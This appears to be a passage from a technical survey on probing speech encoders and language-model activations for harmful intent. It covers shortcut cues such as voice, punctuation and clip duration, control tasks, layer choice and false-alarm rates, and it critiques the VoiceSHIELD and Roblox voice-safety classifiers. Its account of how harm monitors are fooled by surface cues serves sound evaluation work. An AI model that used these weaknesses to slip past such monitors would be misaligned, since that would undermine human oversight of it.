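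In all six models, including the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, near-homophones had more similar representations than synonyms at every layer. Recordings from a single speaker gave nearly the same result. Similarity also rose and fell together across the layers for near-homophones, synonyms and identical words, so moving a monitor to the best layer for words strengthens the signals for both sound and meaning. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) finds the same imbalance in four speech codecs, which compress audio into discrete tokens.

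### An intent test that word counts can pass

Frozen encoders nevertheless do very well on tests that appear to require meaning. In Fluent Speech Commands, the task is to identify the intent of a command such as "turn up the heat in the kitchen". Each of the dataset's 31 intents is a combination of action, object and location. Classifiers on frozen encoders exceed 99% accuracy.

Choi and colleagues compared encoders with a bag-of-words baseline, a decision tree whose only input is how many times each word occurs. With the vocabulary (blue, sea, is, red), "blue sea is blue" becomes (2, 1, 1, 0) and "red sea" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The counts don't record word order or the fact that "red" is more similar to "blue" than to "is".

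The tree scored 100% on both the original split and a split in which no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. The researchers repeated the comparison on Snips SmartLights, which has 1,660 utterances and six intents, such as switching on a light. Across both datasets and all splits, word counts almost always matched or beat a linear classifier on the encoders.

How Fluent.ai, a speech company, made its dataset explains the perfect score. According to *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2019), employees suggested the phrasings before recording began. *End-to-End Neural Transformer Based Spoken Language Understanding* (2020) reports that the 97 speakers made about 30,000 recordings of only 248 distinct phrases. *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2021) found that every phrase in the test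 set also occurs in the training set. A classifier can therefore match a recording to a known phrase and look up the intent.

The comparison slightly favours the tree, which works from written words and so makes no recognition errors. It can also combine words in nonlinear ways, while the encoders had a single linear layer. The tree's success shows that a high score on this test is no evidence that the encoders capture meaning, but it doesn't prove that they fail to.

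To build the harder utterance split that Choi and colleagues later used, Arora and colleagues searched for a test set whose phrases never occur in training and share as few words and two-word sequences as possible with the training phrases, while keeping the mix of intents similar. The table gives their results for a model with frozen speech-recognition layers. Overlap is the percentage of test words, or two-word sequences, that also occur in training.

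| Test set | Word overlap | Two-word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, new speakers | 100 | 100 | 98.5% |
| Harder, new speakers | 100 | 100 | 90.9% |
| New phrases | 98.0 | 87.4 | 86.0% |
| New phrases, least overlap | 91.0 | 69.9 | 73.4% |

Unfamiliar phrasing lowers this model's score by 25 points, compared with about 8 for a harder set of speakers. The decision tree also falls short of a perfect score on the last split, because it cannot relate an unseen word to the words it trained on. Knowledge of meaning helps on this split. When Arora and colleagues gave a text classifier the correct transcripts, word vectors from BERT, a text model that represents words in context, improved its accuracy by 12%. The speech encoders did not consistently outperform word counts.

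A harm monitor needs to recognise a familiar intent in new words and to distinguish different intents expressed in the same words. The utterance split tests only the first of these abilities.

### The same words with opposite intent

Harm datasets can have the same flaw as Fluent Speech Commands. If the harmful and harmless requests use different vocabulary, a probe can score well by recognising a few dozen words, and testing on new speakers would not reveal this.

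Some toxicity detectors rely on word lists by design. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes one, ETOX, which cannot use context to identify when a word with several meanings is toxic. A learned probe can unintentionally work like such a list. *DeToxy* (2021), which introduces a dataset of toxic speech, argues that classifiers trained directly on audio reduce the keyword bias of text-based ones. The bag-of-words result is a reason to test that claim separately for each classifier.

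Consider two requests:

- "Help me hurt him before he can stop me."
- "Help me stop him before he can hurt me."

The first asks for help with an attack and the second for help with self-defence, but they contain the same nine words, so any classifier that uses only word counts must give them the same score. If every harmful request in a test set were paired with a harmless one made of the same words, the two groups would have identical score distributions, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

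A meaning-sensitive probe would score the first request, the attack, higher than the plea for protection. That result would not prove that the probe detects intent, because counts of two-word sequences can also separate the pair. "Hurt him" occurs only in the attack, and "hurt me" only in the plea. The probe should also give a high score to "Show me a way to injure that man while he's defenceless", which shares hardly any of those sequences. A convincing test needs examples that use the same words for opposite intents, as well as examples that express the same intent in different words.

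A linear probe on averaged frames is closer to a bag of words than it looks. For $T$ frames $h_1,\dots,h_T$ with average $\bar h$, its score before the logistic function is

$$w^{\top}\bar h+b=b+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^{\top}h_t.$$

The probe scores each frame separately and averages the results. If a frame's vector depended only on the current word, each word would contribute a fixed amount per frame, and two requests with the same words in a different order would score differently only if the durations of those words differed. Word order can affect the score only to the extent that attention has mixed it into the frames. Encoders do mix context into their frames, but the probe can separate such requests by intent only if that context includes who is hurting whom.

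### Distance is not the same as recoverability

Choi and colleagues also found some evidence that speech encoders capture meaning, since synonyms were closer together in the encoders' representations than random pairs of words. This held even when one word was English and the other came from another language, including in WavLM Large, which was trained only on English. Words with shared roots may explain part of the cross-language result, because pairs like "music" and the Spanish "música" are similar in both sound and meaning.

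A toy example with three coordinates reproduces Choi and colleagues' ordering and illustrates Huo and Dunbar's objection to cosine similarity. The first two coordinates describe sound, and the third is 1 for an animal and −1 for anything else.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| dig | (10, 0, −1) | 0.98 |
| puppy | (0, 10, 1) | 0.01 |
| putty | (0, 10, −1) | −0.01 |

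"Dog" is much closer to "dig" than to "puppy", and only slightly closer to "puppy" than to the unrelated word "putty". Yet a linear probe that uses the third coordinate separates animals from everything else without error. Harmful intent could likewise be easy to decode from a layer where it hardly affects distances. Choi and colleagues similarly note that information can exist in vectors without determining how far apart they are.

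Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, tried both approaches on wav2vec 2.0 Base. They repeated the word-pair comparison, then used one speaker's recordings of 117 words in nine groups, such as vegetables, vehicles, and ethical and legal terms. They chose words within each group that sounded different from one another. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, gave an eight-dimensional subspace in which the words clustered by meaning. The clustering was strongest at layer 7, in line with the earlier layer maps.

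The strength of that clustering is hard to interpret because the vectors have 768 dimensions, there are only 117 words, and the study does not report testing the directions on held-out words. The peak at layer 7 is better evidence because every layer has the same number of dimensions and so the same room for overfitting.

### Meaning in whole sentences

In the sentence-similarity test by Pasad and colleagues, the best layers beat a count of shared words, but part of that advantage may come from sound. The count presumably treats "dog" and "dogs" as unrelated, whereas an encoder gives them similar representations because they sound alike.

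In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues (2025) trained HuBERT Large and BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences. The two were similarly accurate on positive sentences (93.3% for HuBERT and 95.0% for BERT), but on negative ones HuBERT reached only 87.5%, compared with BERT's 93.2%. The researchers suggest that this is because sentiment in speech depends more on intonation. However, they generated the recordings from the text dataset with a text-to-speech program, so the labels depend only on the words. A weaker representation of negation in HuBERT would explain the gap at least as well, and would also matter for harmful requests.

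The broadest evidence that speech encoders represent sentence meaning comes from Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* They averaged the frames of a spoken sentence and trained a linear map from that average to a text model's vector for the English version. They checked whether the correct sentence, out of 350 English test sentences, had the vector nearest to the map's output. Their main average scores exclude English recordings, because the map could match spoken English words to the same written words.

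The encoder w2v-BERT 2.0 found the right sentence 36% of the time on average across 39 languages, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The average rose to 52% when the probe learned how much weight to give each frame, so meaning is unevenly spread over the frames and plain averaging dilutes it. On languages left out of the probes' training, and with names of people and places removed from the text, the two strongest encoders still found the right sentence 33% and 31% of the time, compared with 6% for a WavLM model trained only on English.

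On Bible recordings with one speaker per language, the same WavLM model averaged 48%, compared with 13% on recordings from many speakers. The two sets also differ in text and size, but Krahn and Fosler-Lussier attribute the inflated scores to cues specific to a voice or recording channel. A harm probe developed with a single synthetic voice could score too high for the same reason. Fine-tuning the largest encoder for transcription raised its average from 30% to at least 76%, so results for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT probably understate how much a probe could recover from a speech-recognition encoder.

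This kind of retrieval is still easier than detecting harm. The candidate sentences cover different subjects, so a probe that recovers a few content words can often find the right sentence. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier acknowledge that lexical cues may contribute.

Whisper's encoder shows a similar pattern. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, matched recordings in English, French and German to their Mandarin and Japanese translations, after removing sentences with names, loanwords or other similar-sounding terms. Matching remained well above chance in the last layers of Whisper large-v2. A comparison of two similar models, one trained without speech translation, suggests that translation training accounts for much of this result. The researchers scored two recordings by pairing each frame with its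 closest counterpart anywhere in the other recording, so the score, like a bag of words, ignores order unless the frames themselves encode it.

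## How training data and readout choices mislead harm probes

A probe's high accuracy at an early layer may not mean that harmful intent is decodable there, because the probe can fail on harmful prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden vectors of three text language models. On new prompts from the training datasets, the first-layer classifiers were 94% to 98% accurate. On AdvBench, a harmful dataset not used in training, they detected only 23% to 33% of the prompts. Classifiers on the middle and last layers did little better, detecting 32% to 46%.

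The classifiers had learned cues that accompanied harm in the training data. Classifiers using only counts of words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Last-layer classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers relied on easier cues even though the language models themselves could tell the difference, recognising at least 96% of harmful prompts when asked directly.

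Because most harmful-speech datasets are text benchmarks read aloud, the recordings inherit the cues in the wording and add others of their own.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels at random, refit the probe and test it on held-out requests. The AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information has probably leaked between training and test data, for instance because recordings of the same sentence shared a label after the shuffle and ended up in both sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats the shuffle at every layer, with ten permutations, which also shows whether some layers have a built-in advantage. The check can't detect a misleading cue such as the speaker's voice, because shuffling breaks the label's link to voice as well as to harm. A probe that relies entirely on voice will therefore pass.

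Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older text model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with such a task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined

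$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer raised real accuracy by only 0.1 points but raised control accuracy to 92.8%, which cut selectivity to 4.5. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 and lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points. Limiting a probe's capacity can therefore improve selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to regularize a network during training, did not reliably help.

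Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can rely on it more. A harm probe could score higher on a low layer for the same reason.

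Harm probes need a different control task because each request has a single label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls for yes-or-no labels that could be adapted. The suspected shortcut in that paper is a vector's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. For speech, these controls could use the speaker instead of position. Shuffling labels within each speaker preserves that speaker's share of harmful requests, so a control probe can beat chance only by using the speaker's identity. If one voice reads all the harmful requests and another reads all the harmless ones, the shuffle changes nothing, and selectivity is zero.

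*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still recommends control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that a high control score reflects only the probe, since the model's vectors may already encode what the control task requires. This matters especially for speech, where even a weak probe can identify speakers, so a high score on a speaker control is better evidence of an available shortcut than of a probe with too much capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, including the bits needed to convey the probe itself.

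### Holding out speakers, sentences and topics

A random split of recordings can put the same sentence, speaker or topic in both training and test data. All recordings of a sentence should stay on the same side of the split, and a harmful request should stay with its matched harmless version. Holding out speakers tests whether the probe works on new voices, and holding out topics tests whether it works on new subjects, such as whether a probe trained on fraud recognises harmful requests about weapons.

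Even a careful split within one collection can overstate how well a probe generalises. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested nine text models on seven safety benchmarks, keeping paired prompts together when splitting the data. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941, but this fell to 0.842 when the probe was trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. A method that scored each layer along its difference of class means and then combined the layers fell much less, from 0.911 to 0.889. The optimised boundaries separated the classes more sharply in training, but they kept only 43% of that separation on average on the held-out benchmark, while the class-mean directions kept all of it. A ranking of layers by optimised probes on one dataset may therefore partly measure how well each layer encodes features specific to that dataset.

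More varied training data seems to help. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) average vectors over tokens, select the most useful dimensions at every layer and pass them to a small neural network trained on seven benchmarks. On an unseen benchmark of reasoning traces, their detector outperformed dedicated safety classifiers built on the same backbones, by an average of 11.2% in F1 score for the 8-billion-parameter models. Internal vectors can therefore support a useful harm detector, but a detector that combines all layers provides little evidence about where harm first becomes decodable.

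### Two harm directions at the same layer

How a probe summarises tokens can change both the direction it finds and the layer that looks best. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 small text models from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and an "abliterated" version with the refusal direction removed from its weights. He fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, used another 50 of each to choose the layer, and tested the directions on held-out prompts and three unseen datasets.

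Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the last character exceeded an AUROC of 0.99. After final punctuation was removed, the best method still averaged 0.982 across the 12 models. Abliterated models scored within 0.003 of their instruction-tuned counterparts, which suggests that the probes were not merely detecting refusal.

Llorente-Saguer then compared two readouts in the four instruction-tuned models. One took the largest value of each dimension over all the request's tokens, and the other used only the last token of the formatted prompt. At the same layer, the resulting harm directions were 73° apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. They overlapped more than unrelated directions normally would in a space of around a thousand dimensions, but still differed substantially.

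Each direction still worked on vectors from the other readout, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the vectors and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 for the last-token readout, but changed by at most 0.02 for the readout that took the maximum. A probe therefore finds a direction that suits its readout, and there may be no single "harm direction" for a layer. He ran no steering experiments, so it is unknown which of the two directions, if either, the model uses.

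The best layer on validation data changed too:

| Model | Maximum over tokens, chat format | Last token, chat format | Last token, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15 | 15 | 16 |

In Qwen2.5, the scoring rule made an even larger difference. When each plain prompt was assigned its highest token score, scores along a fitted direction had AUROCs below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 of 24, while scores based on the angle between each vector and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 throughout. Depending on the rule used, a researcher could conclude that harm is hard to decode through most of the model or easy to decode almost everywhere.

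### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A fair test of a harm probe needs harmless prompts with alarming words. XSTest provides 250 of them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", along with 200 unsafe prompts that use similar vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to train logistic probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes read the average of the last eight tokens' activations. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, such as homonyms or historical events, and always tested on a group left out of training.

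The probes detected more than keywords on this dataset. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only baseline, a classifier using short character sequences. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, so length was not a useful cue.

The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text baseline. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of those prompts may be mislabelled, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. Even so, a monitor that flagged prompts this way would block many legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

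Tsatsos's probe thresholds did not carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench. Each was set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, which received lower scores overall. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the probes' AUROCs also fell on OR-Bench. The same threshold problem may explain part of the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported, since they tested on datasets that contained only harmful prompts, where accuracy depends on a threshold carried over from training. Ranking can transfer better than a threshold does. Llorente-Saguer's AdvBench directions had an AUROC of about 0.96 on HarmBench, another harmful dataset.

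Probes transferred better between versions of a model. When Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model trained from that base, its AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the difference between the safe and unsafe class means had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe's score changes only when the representation moves along the probe's weight vector, so much of the representation can move without affecting the score. Some developers of audio language models also continue training a text backbone, which is a reason to try reusing a text probe there, though Tsatsos didn't test speech.

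### A range of good layers

Tsatsos chose each probe's layer separately for every test group, using only the other seven groups. Any two of these training sets shared six groups, yet the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. Using one fixed layer per model gave nearly the same transfer results, so many of these layers were probably about equally good.

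Random variation alone can make one layer look best. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016. Comparing layers on the same requests is somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.005 still means little. The highest of 24 noisy scores is likely to overstate that layer's true performance, so researchers should choose the layer on validation data and measure its performance on separate test data. Reporting the range of layers whose scores are statistically close to the best is more informative than reporting only the top layer.

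Foo and Lee found near-perfect AUROC at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni and at every other backbone layer they tested, so their scores give no evidence about where harm first becomes decodable. They used one synthetic voice throughout. They suspect that the templates behind their harmless prompts contribute to the high scores, and refitting with natural harmless prompts also weakened the effect of ablation.

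### When harmful requests are rare

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a monitor for public use is usable only at thresholds where false alarms are rare. In Llorente-Saguer's study, two ways of fitting a direction had similar average AUROCs (0.975 and 0.982), but at a 1% false-positive rate, one caught 71% of harmful prompts and the other 80%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test set but caught only 30% at that rate.

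Whether an alarm is likely to be real also depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of them and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 30% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 30. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only 30 of its 1,029 alarms, or about 3%, are real. Catching all 100 harmful requests at the same false-positive rate would raise this to about 9%. If the monitor still caught 30%, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half its alarms to be real.

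Such a low rate is hard even to measure. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means seven or eight false alarms, and 0.03% means less than one. A small spoken test set with 100 harmless clips can't reliably distinguish 1% from zero. Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to a slower, more accurate check, but not if it triggers an immediate refusal.

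### Cues that come from the recording

If harmful and harmless requests are spoken by different voices, harm will seem decodable from the lowest layers. This can also happen in an encoder fine-tuned for transcription. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found that such training made speakers harder to identify in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base, but speaker identification accuracy stayed above the baseline at every layer.

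Mixing natural and synthetic speech creates a similar problem. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that replacing one turn of a harmless dialogue with a synthetic version raised audio language models' safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031, while word error rates barely changed. The shift is small but appeared with every model tested. The remedy is to use the same voices and the same mix of natural and synthetic speech for both classes, then test the probe on new speakers. Using one voice for everything also removes the cue, but it doesn't show whether the probe works on other people. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes one set of neutral recordings and another with varied accents, ages, genders, emotions and background sounds, so a probe trained on the first could be tested on the second.

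Even when a speech synthesiser uses a single voice, it may give questions a different intonation from commands, and pitch is easiest to read at layer 1. Pairing harmful and harmless requests of the same grammatical form would show whether a probe relies on intonation.

Clip length also makes harm seem decodable too early, especially in encoders that pad the input. Suppose speech fills a fraction $f$ of Whisper's 30-second window. If speech frames average $\mu_S$ and padding frames average $\mu_P$, the average over all frames is

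$$\bar h=f\mu_S+(1-f)\mu_P.$$

A four-second request has $f\approx0.13$ and an eight-second one $f\approx0.27$. A linear probe can therefore read duration from the average at any layer where speech and padding differ, without learning anything about the words. Averaging only over speech frames removes this cue. Researchers can also match durations between the classes and report how well a classifier does with duration alone. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* describes limits on clip duration and equal loudness across all its harm categories.

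Differences in microphone, compression or background noise between harmful and harmless recordings also favour the lowest layers, and in wav2vec 2.0 perhaps the top ones, which partly return to describing the input sound. A probe trained on the silence before the speaker begins can expose these differences. It must use the raw spectrogram, because attention can carry information about later speech into an encoder's silent frames. If this probe predicts harm, the recordings themselves differ. Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one is another check, but both need the same readout. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) found in *Analyzing analytical methods* that pooling over whole utterances clearly separated trained from untrained speech models. With single frames, a phoneme classifier showed only a minor difference for one of the three models.

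Averaging over frames can make harm seem detectable at an earlier or later layer. In a speech encoder, it often makes harm appear later, or not at all, because it dilutes information that only a few frames carry. A word lasting 0.3 seconds makes up 7.5% of a four-second request. In the backbone, averaging can make harm appear earlier than the last position would, because an alarming word affects the average from the first layer but affects the last position only after attention carries the information there. A sensible control is to plot the layer curve for each readout, including learned frame weights, and draw conclusions about the model only where the curves agree.

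Encoders that process the whole utterance at once can make harm decodable earlier than encoders that work in two-second blocks. They can also make harm seem detectable before the speaker has expressed it, because early frames may contain information from later speech. A researcher can test for this by comparing a probe on the first two seconds of frames from the full recording with a probe on a recording cut to two seconds before encoding. If the probe does better with the full recording, the advantage probably comes from words that a live monitor would not yet have received.

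## Harm classifiers attached to speech encoders

A harm classifier attached to the speech encoder can flag speech before the backbone produces a word. It does not have to wait for a transcript, and it can use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. If an audio language model already runs the encoder, the only extra computation is a small classifier. These advantages matter little if the classifier has learned to recognise a voice, a noisy room or a few alarming words rather than harmful intent.

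### VoiceSHIELD-Small

VoiceSHIELD-Small, which the company Emvo released in March 2026, keeps its Whisper-small encoder frozen and trains only a small network with one hidden layer. The network's only input is the average of the encoder's final output. Because the network is non-linear, even a perfect score would not show that harm is linearly decodable from that input. It also would not show at which layer harm first becomes linearly decodable, because the network uses no output from earlier layers.

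Ranjan and colleagues at Emvo had voice actors record 6,310 English clips in studios, averaging eight seconds each. Of these, 4,310 are ordinary commands such as "Set a timer for 10 minutes", and 2,000 are attacks on the voice system, such as "What is the user's credit card number?" On 947 test clips, the classifier was 99.16% accurate. It missed 7 of the 300 malicious clips and flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones.

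The measured false-positive rate of 0.15% is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.9%. If 1 request in 1,000 were malicious, about 39% of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.15%, but only about 10% at 0.9%.

The larger problem is that the test may be easy. Ranjan and colleagues don't report how accurately a text classifier or a bag-of-words baseline would label the same clips. In their examples, the malicious requests mention passwords, API keys and system prompts, while the safe ones mention milk, jokes and the weather, so a classifier using only word counts might do very well. They also don't report testing on matched pairs with similar wording, or using a split that puts all of each actor's recordings in either training or testing. Results varied little across five cross-validation folds, but that doesn't show the classifier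 would work on new voices or phrasing if every fold contained the same ones.

Recording conditions may also have helped the classifier. One type of malicious clip has unusual intonation or background noise, and the researchers describe nothing similar in the safe clips. The only false alarm was a safe clip with a non-native accent and two overlapping speakers. That would fit a classifier that had learned to associate unusual sound with malice, though one clip is weak evidence. The researchers attribute four of the seven misses to background noise, even though they describe all the recordings as studio quality.

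The description of the model is also inconsistent. Whisper-small's frames have 768 dimensions, but Ranjan and colleagues give 512. That figure and the eight attention heads they list fit Whisper base, the next smaller model, while the 12 layers they list fit Whisper-small, so it is unclear which encoder produced the results. The miss rate at the default threshold also differs between tables, at 2.33% in one and 2.00% in another. The second table includes recall values of 98.45% and 94.44%, neither of which corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 300.

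### What else a classifier can read from Whisper

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder of Whisper large-v3, averaging the frames at each of its 32 layers (*Beyond Transcription*, 2025). A probe for the speaker's gender reached 94.6% accuracy at layer 25, and a probe separating clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones reached 90.0% at layer 27. For a probe that distinguished four accents, the main text reports 97.0% at layer 22, but the layer-by-layer results in the appendix peak at 82.5%. Both figures are far above the 25% expected from guessing.

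At layer 0, accuracy was only 55.5% for gender and 58.4% for noise. Speaker information usually peaks in the lower layers of HuBERT and WavLM, but in Whisper a harm probe that relies on the speaker's voice could improve towards the upper layers, as a probe that detects meaning would be expected to.

Word meaning is also easiest to detect in the upper layers. Glazer and colleagues synthesised single words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier on Whisper's final output can therefore use gender, noise, accent or word category, whichever best predicts the label in its training data.

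There is some evidence that the encoder combines words with their context. In one experiment, researchers synthesised 700 sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word in 153 cases. Replacing activations in parts of the encoder with activations from white noise corrected 130 of these errors, so the encoder had contributed to them. Detecting intent also requires context, but working out who wants to do what to whom is much harder than predicting a likely word.

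### Roblox's classifier for voice chat

In *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), the gaming platform Roblox describes a classifier it trained on real conversations. The classifier is designed to detect violations of the platform's rules, such as profanity, bullying and sexual content, rather than harmful requests to an assistant. Roblox had almost no labelled speech when it started, so it transcribed recordings with a speech recogniser, labelled the transcripts with its existing text filter, and trained an audio model to predict those labels. Human moderators labelled the evaluation data.

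Roblox's voice chat classifier needs no transcript, but its training labels were based only on transcribed words. Those labels provided little training signal about tone, except where tone happened to predict the words. Roblox says that the classifier is as accurate as the transcription pipeline that labelled its training data, and that the company skips transcription because transcribing all voice chat would be too slow and expensive.

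Tests on real conversation also show which kinds of harm are easy to detect. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, fine-tuned a Whisper-small encoder on 4,080 hours of English voice chat from Roblox. For a second version, they added a training loss that pulled the averaged speech vector towards a text encoder's vector for the transcript. The table gives average precision on human-labelled speech.

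| Category | Share of test audio | Speech only | With text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4 | 37.9 |

Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to a category's share of the data, so the profanity score partly reflects how common profanity is in this test set. But the classifier does much better on racism than on dating or sexting, even though the two categories are about equally common. Liu and colleagues suggest that profanity and racism depend more on keywords, while the other two categories depend more on meaning.

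Text alignment helped most at the last of the encoder's 12 layers, where it raised the mean over the four categories from 58.2 to 62.8. With alignment at layers 1 and 6, the mean reached only 60.0. This suggests that the top layer is the best place to add information about meaning during training. It doesn't show where an unmodified Whisper represents harm, because the researchers fine-tuned every layer.

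Roblox has since raised the classifier's English recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 30.9% to 59.1%, according to its *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025). Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) describes training the third version on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech. At the same false-positive rate, Roblox's model card lists recall of 67.9% for English and between 29.5% (Czech) and 75.2% (Polish) for other languages.

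About 68.5% of the English alarms were real, which implies that roughly 3% of the test clips contained violations. If only 1 in 1,000 clips did, about 6% of the alarms would be real.

VoiceSHIELD-Small's results look far better, with 97.7% recall at a much lower false-positive rate, but its whole dataset contains only about 14 hours of audio. The two systems detect different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is more likely due to an easier test than a better classifier.

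Even an imperfect classifier can be useful when an alarm has mild consequences. Roblox set conservative thresholds and used the alarms to notify people about their language, starting with warnings. After the initial rollout, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4%.

### When tone of voice helps

Tone matters more for abuse than for most harmful requests. Sarcasm can turn a compliment into an insult, but a request for malware is harmful even when politely worded.

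*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared speech and text features on 52,062 clips of real Mandarin speech. A classifier using features from XLS-R, a large multilingual speech encoder, had an F1 score of 60.9, compared with 57.5 for one using a text embedding of the transcript. Combining both with features from an emotion model raised the score to 64.2. Emotion features alone scored 48.0, slightly less than the 48.6 that flagging every clip would give.

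Audio's advantage over text may be smaller on other data. Luo and colleagues selected nearly all the clips by using a text classifier to find transcripts that looked toxic. Most of the harmless clips therefore had suspicious wording too, which made the words less useful for telling them apart from the harmful ones.

In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) labelled whether each clip's toxicity came from its words, its delivery or both. Their classifier, built on wav2vec 2.0, recognised 92% to 98% of the test clips that were toxic only in delivery, depending on the category. But the researchers synthesised about 95% of such clips in the dataset, using voice characters chosen to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the characters rather than toxic delivery. Its balanced accuracy fell to 72.3% on a separate dataset, but the labels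 there depend only on words, so this result is little evidence of how well it detects toxic tone.

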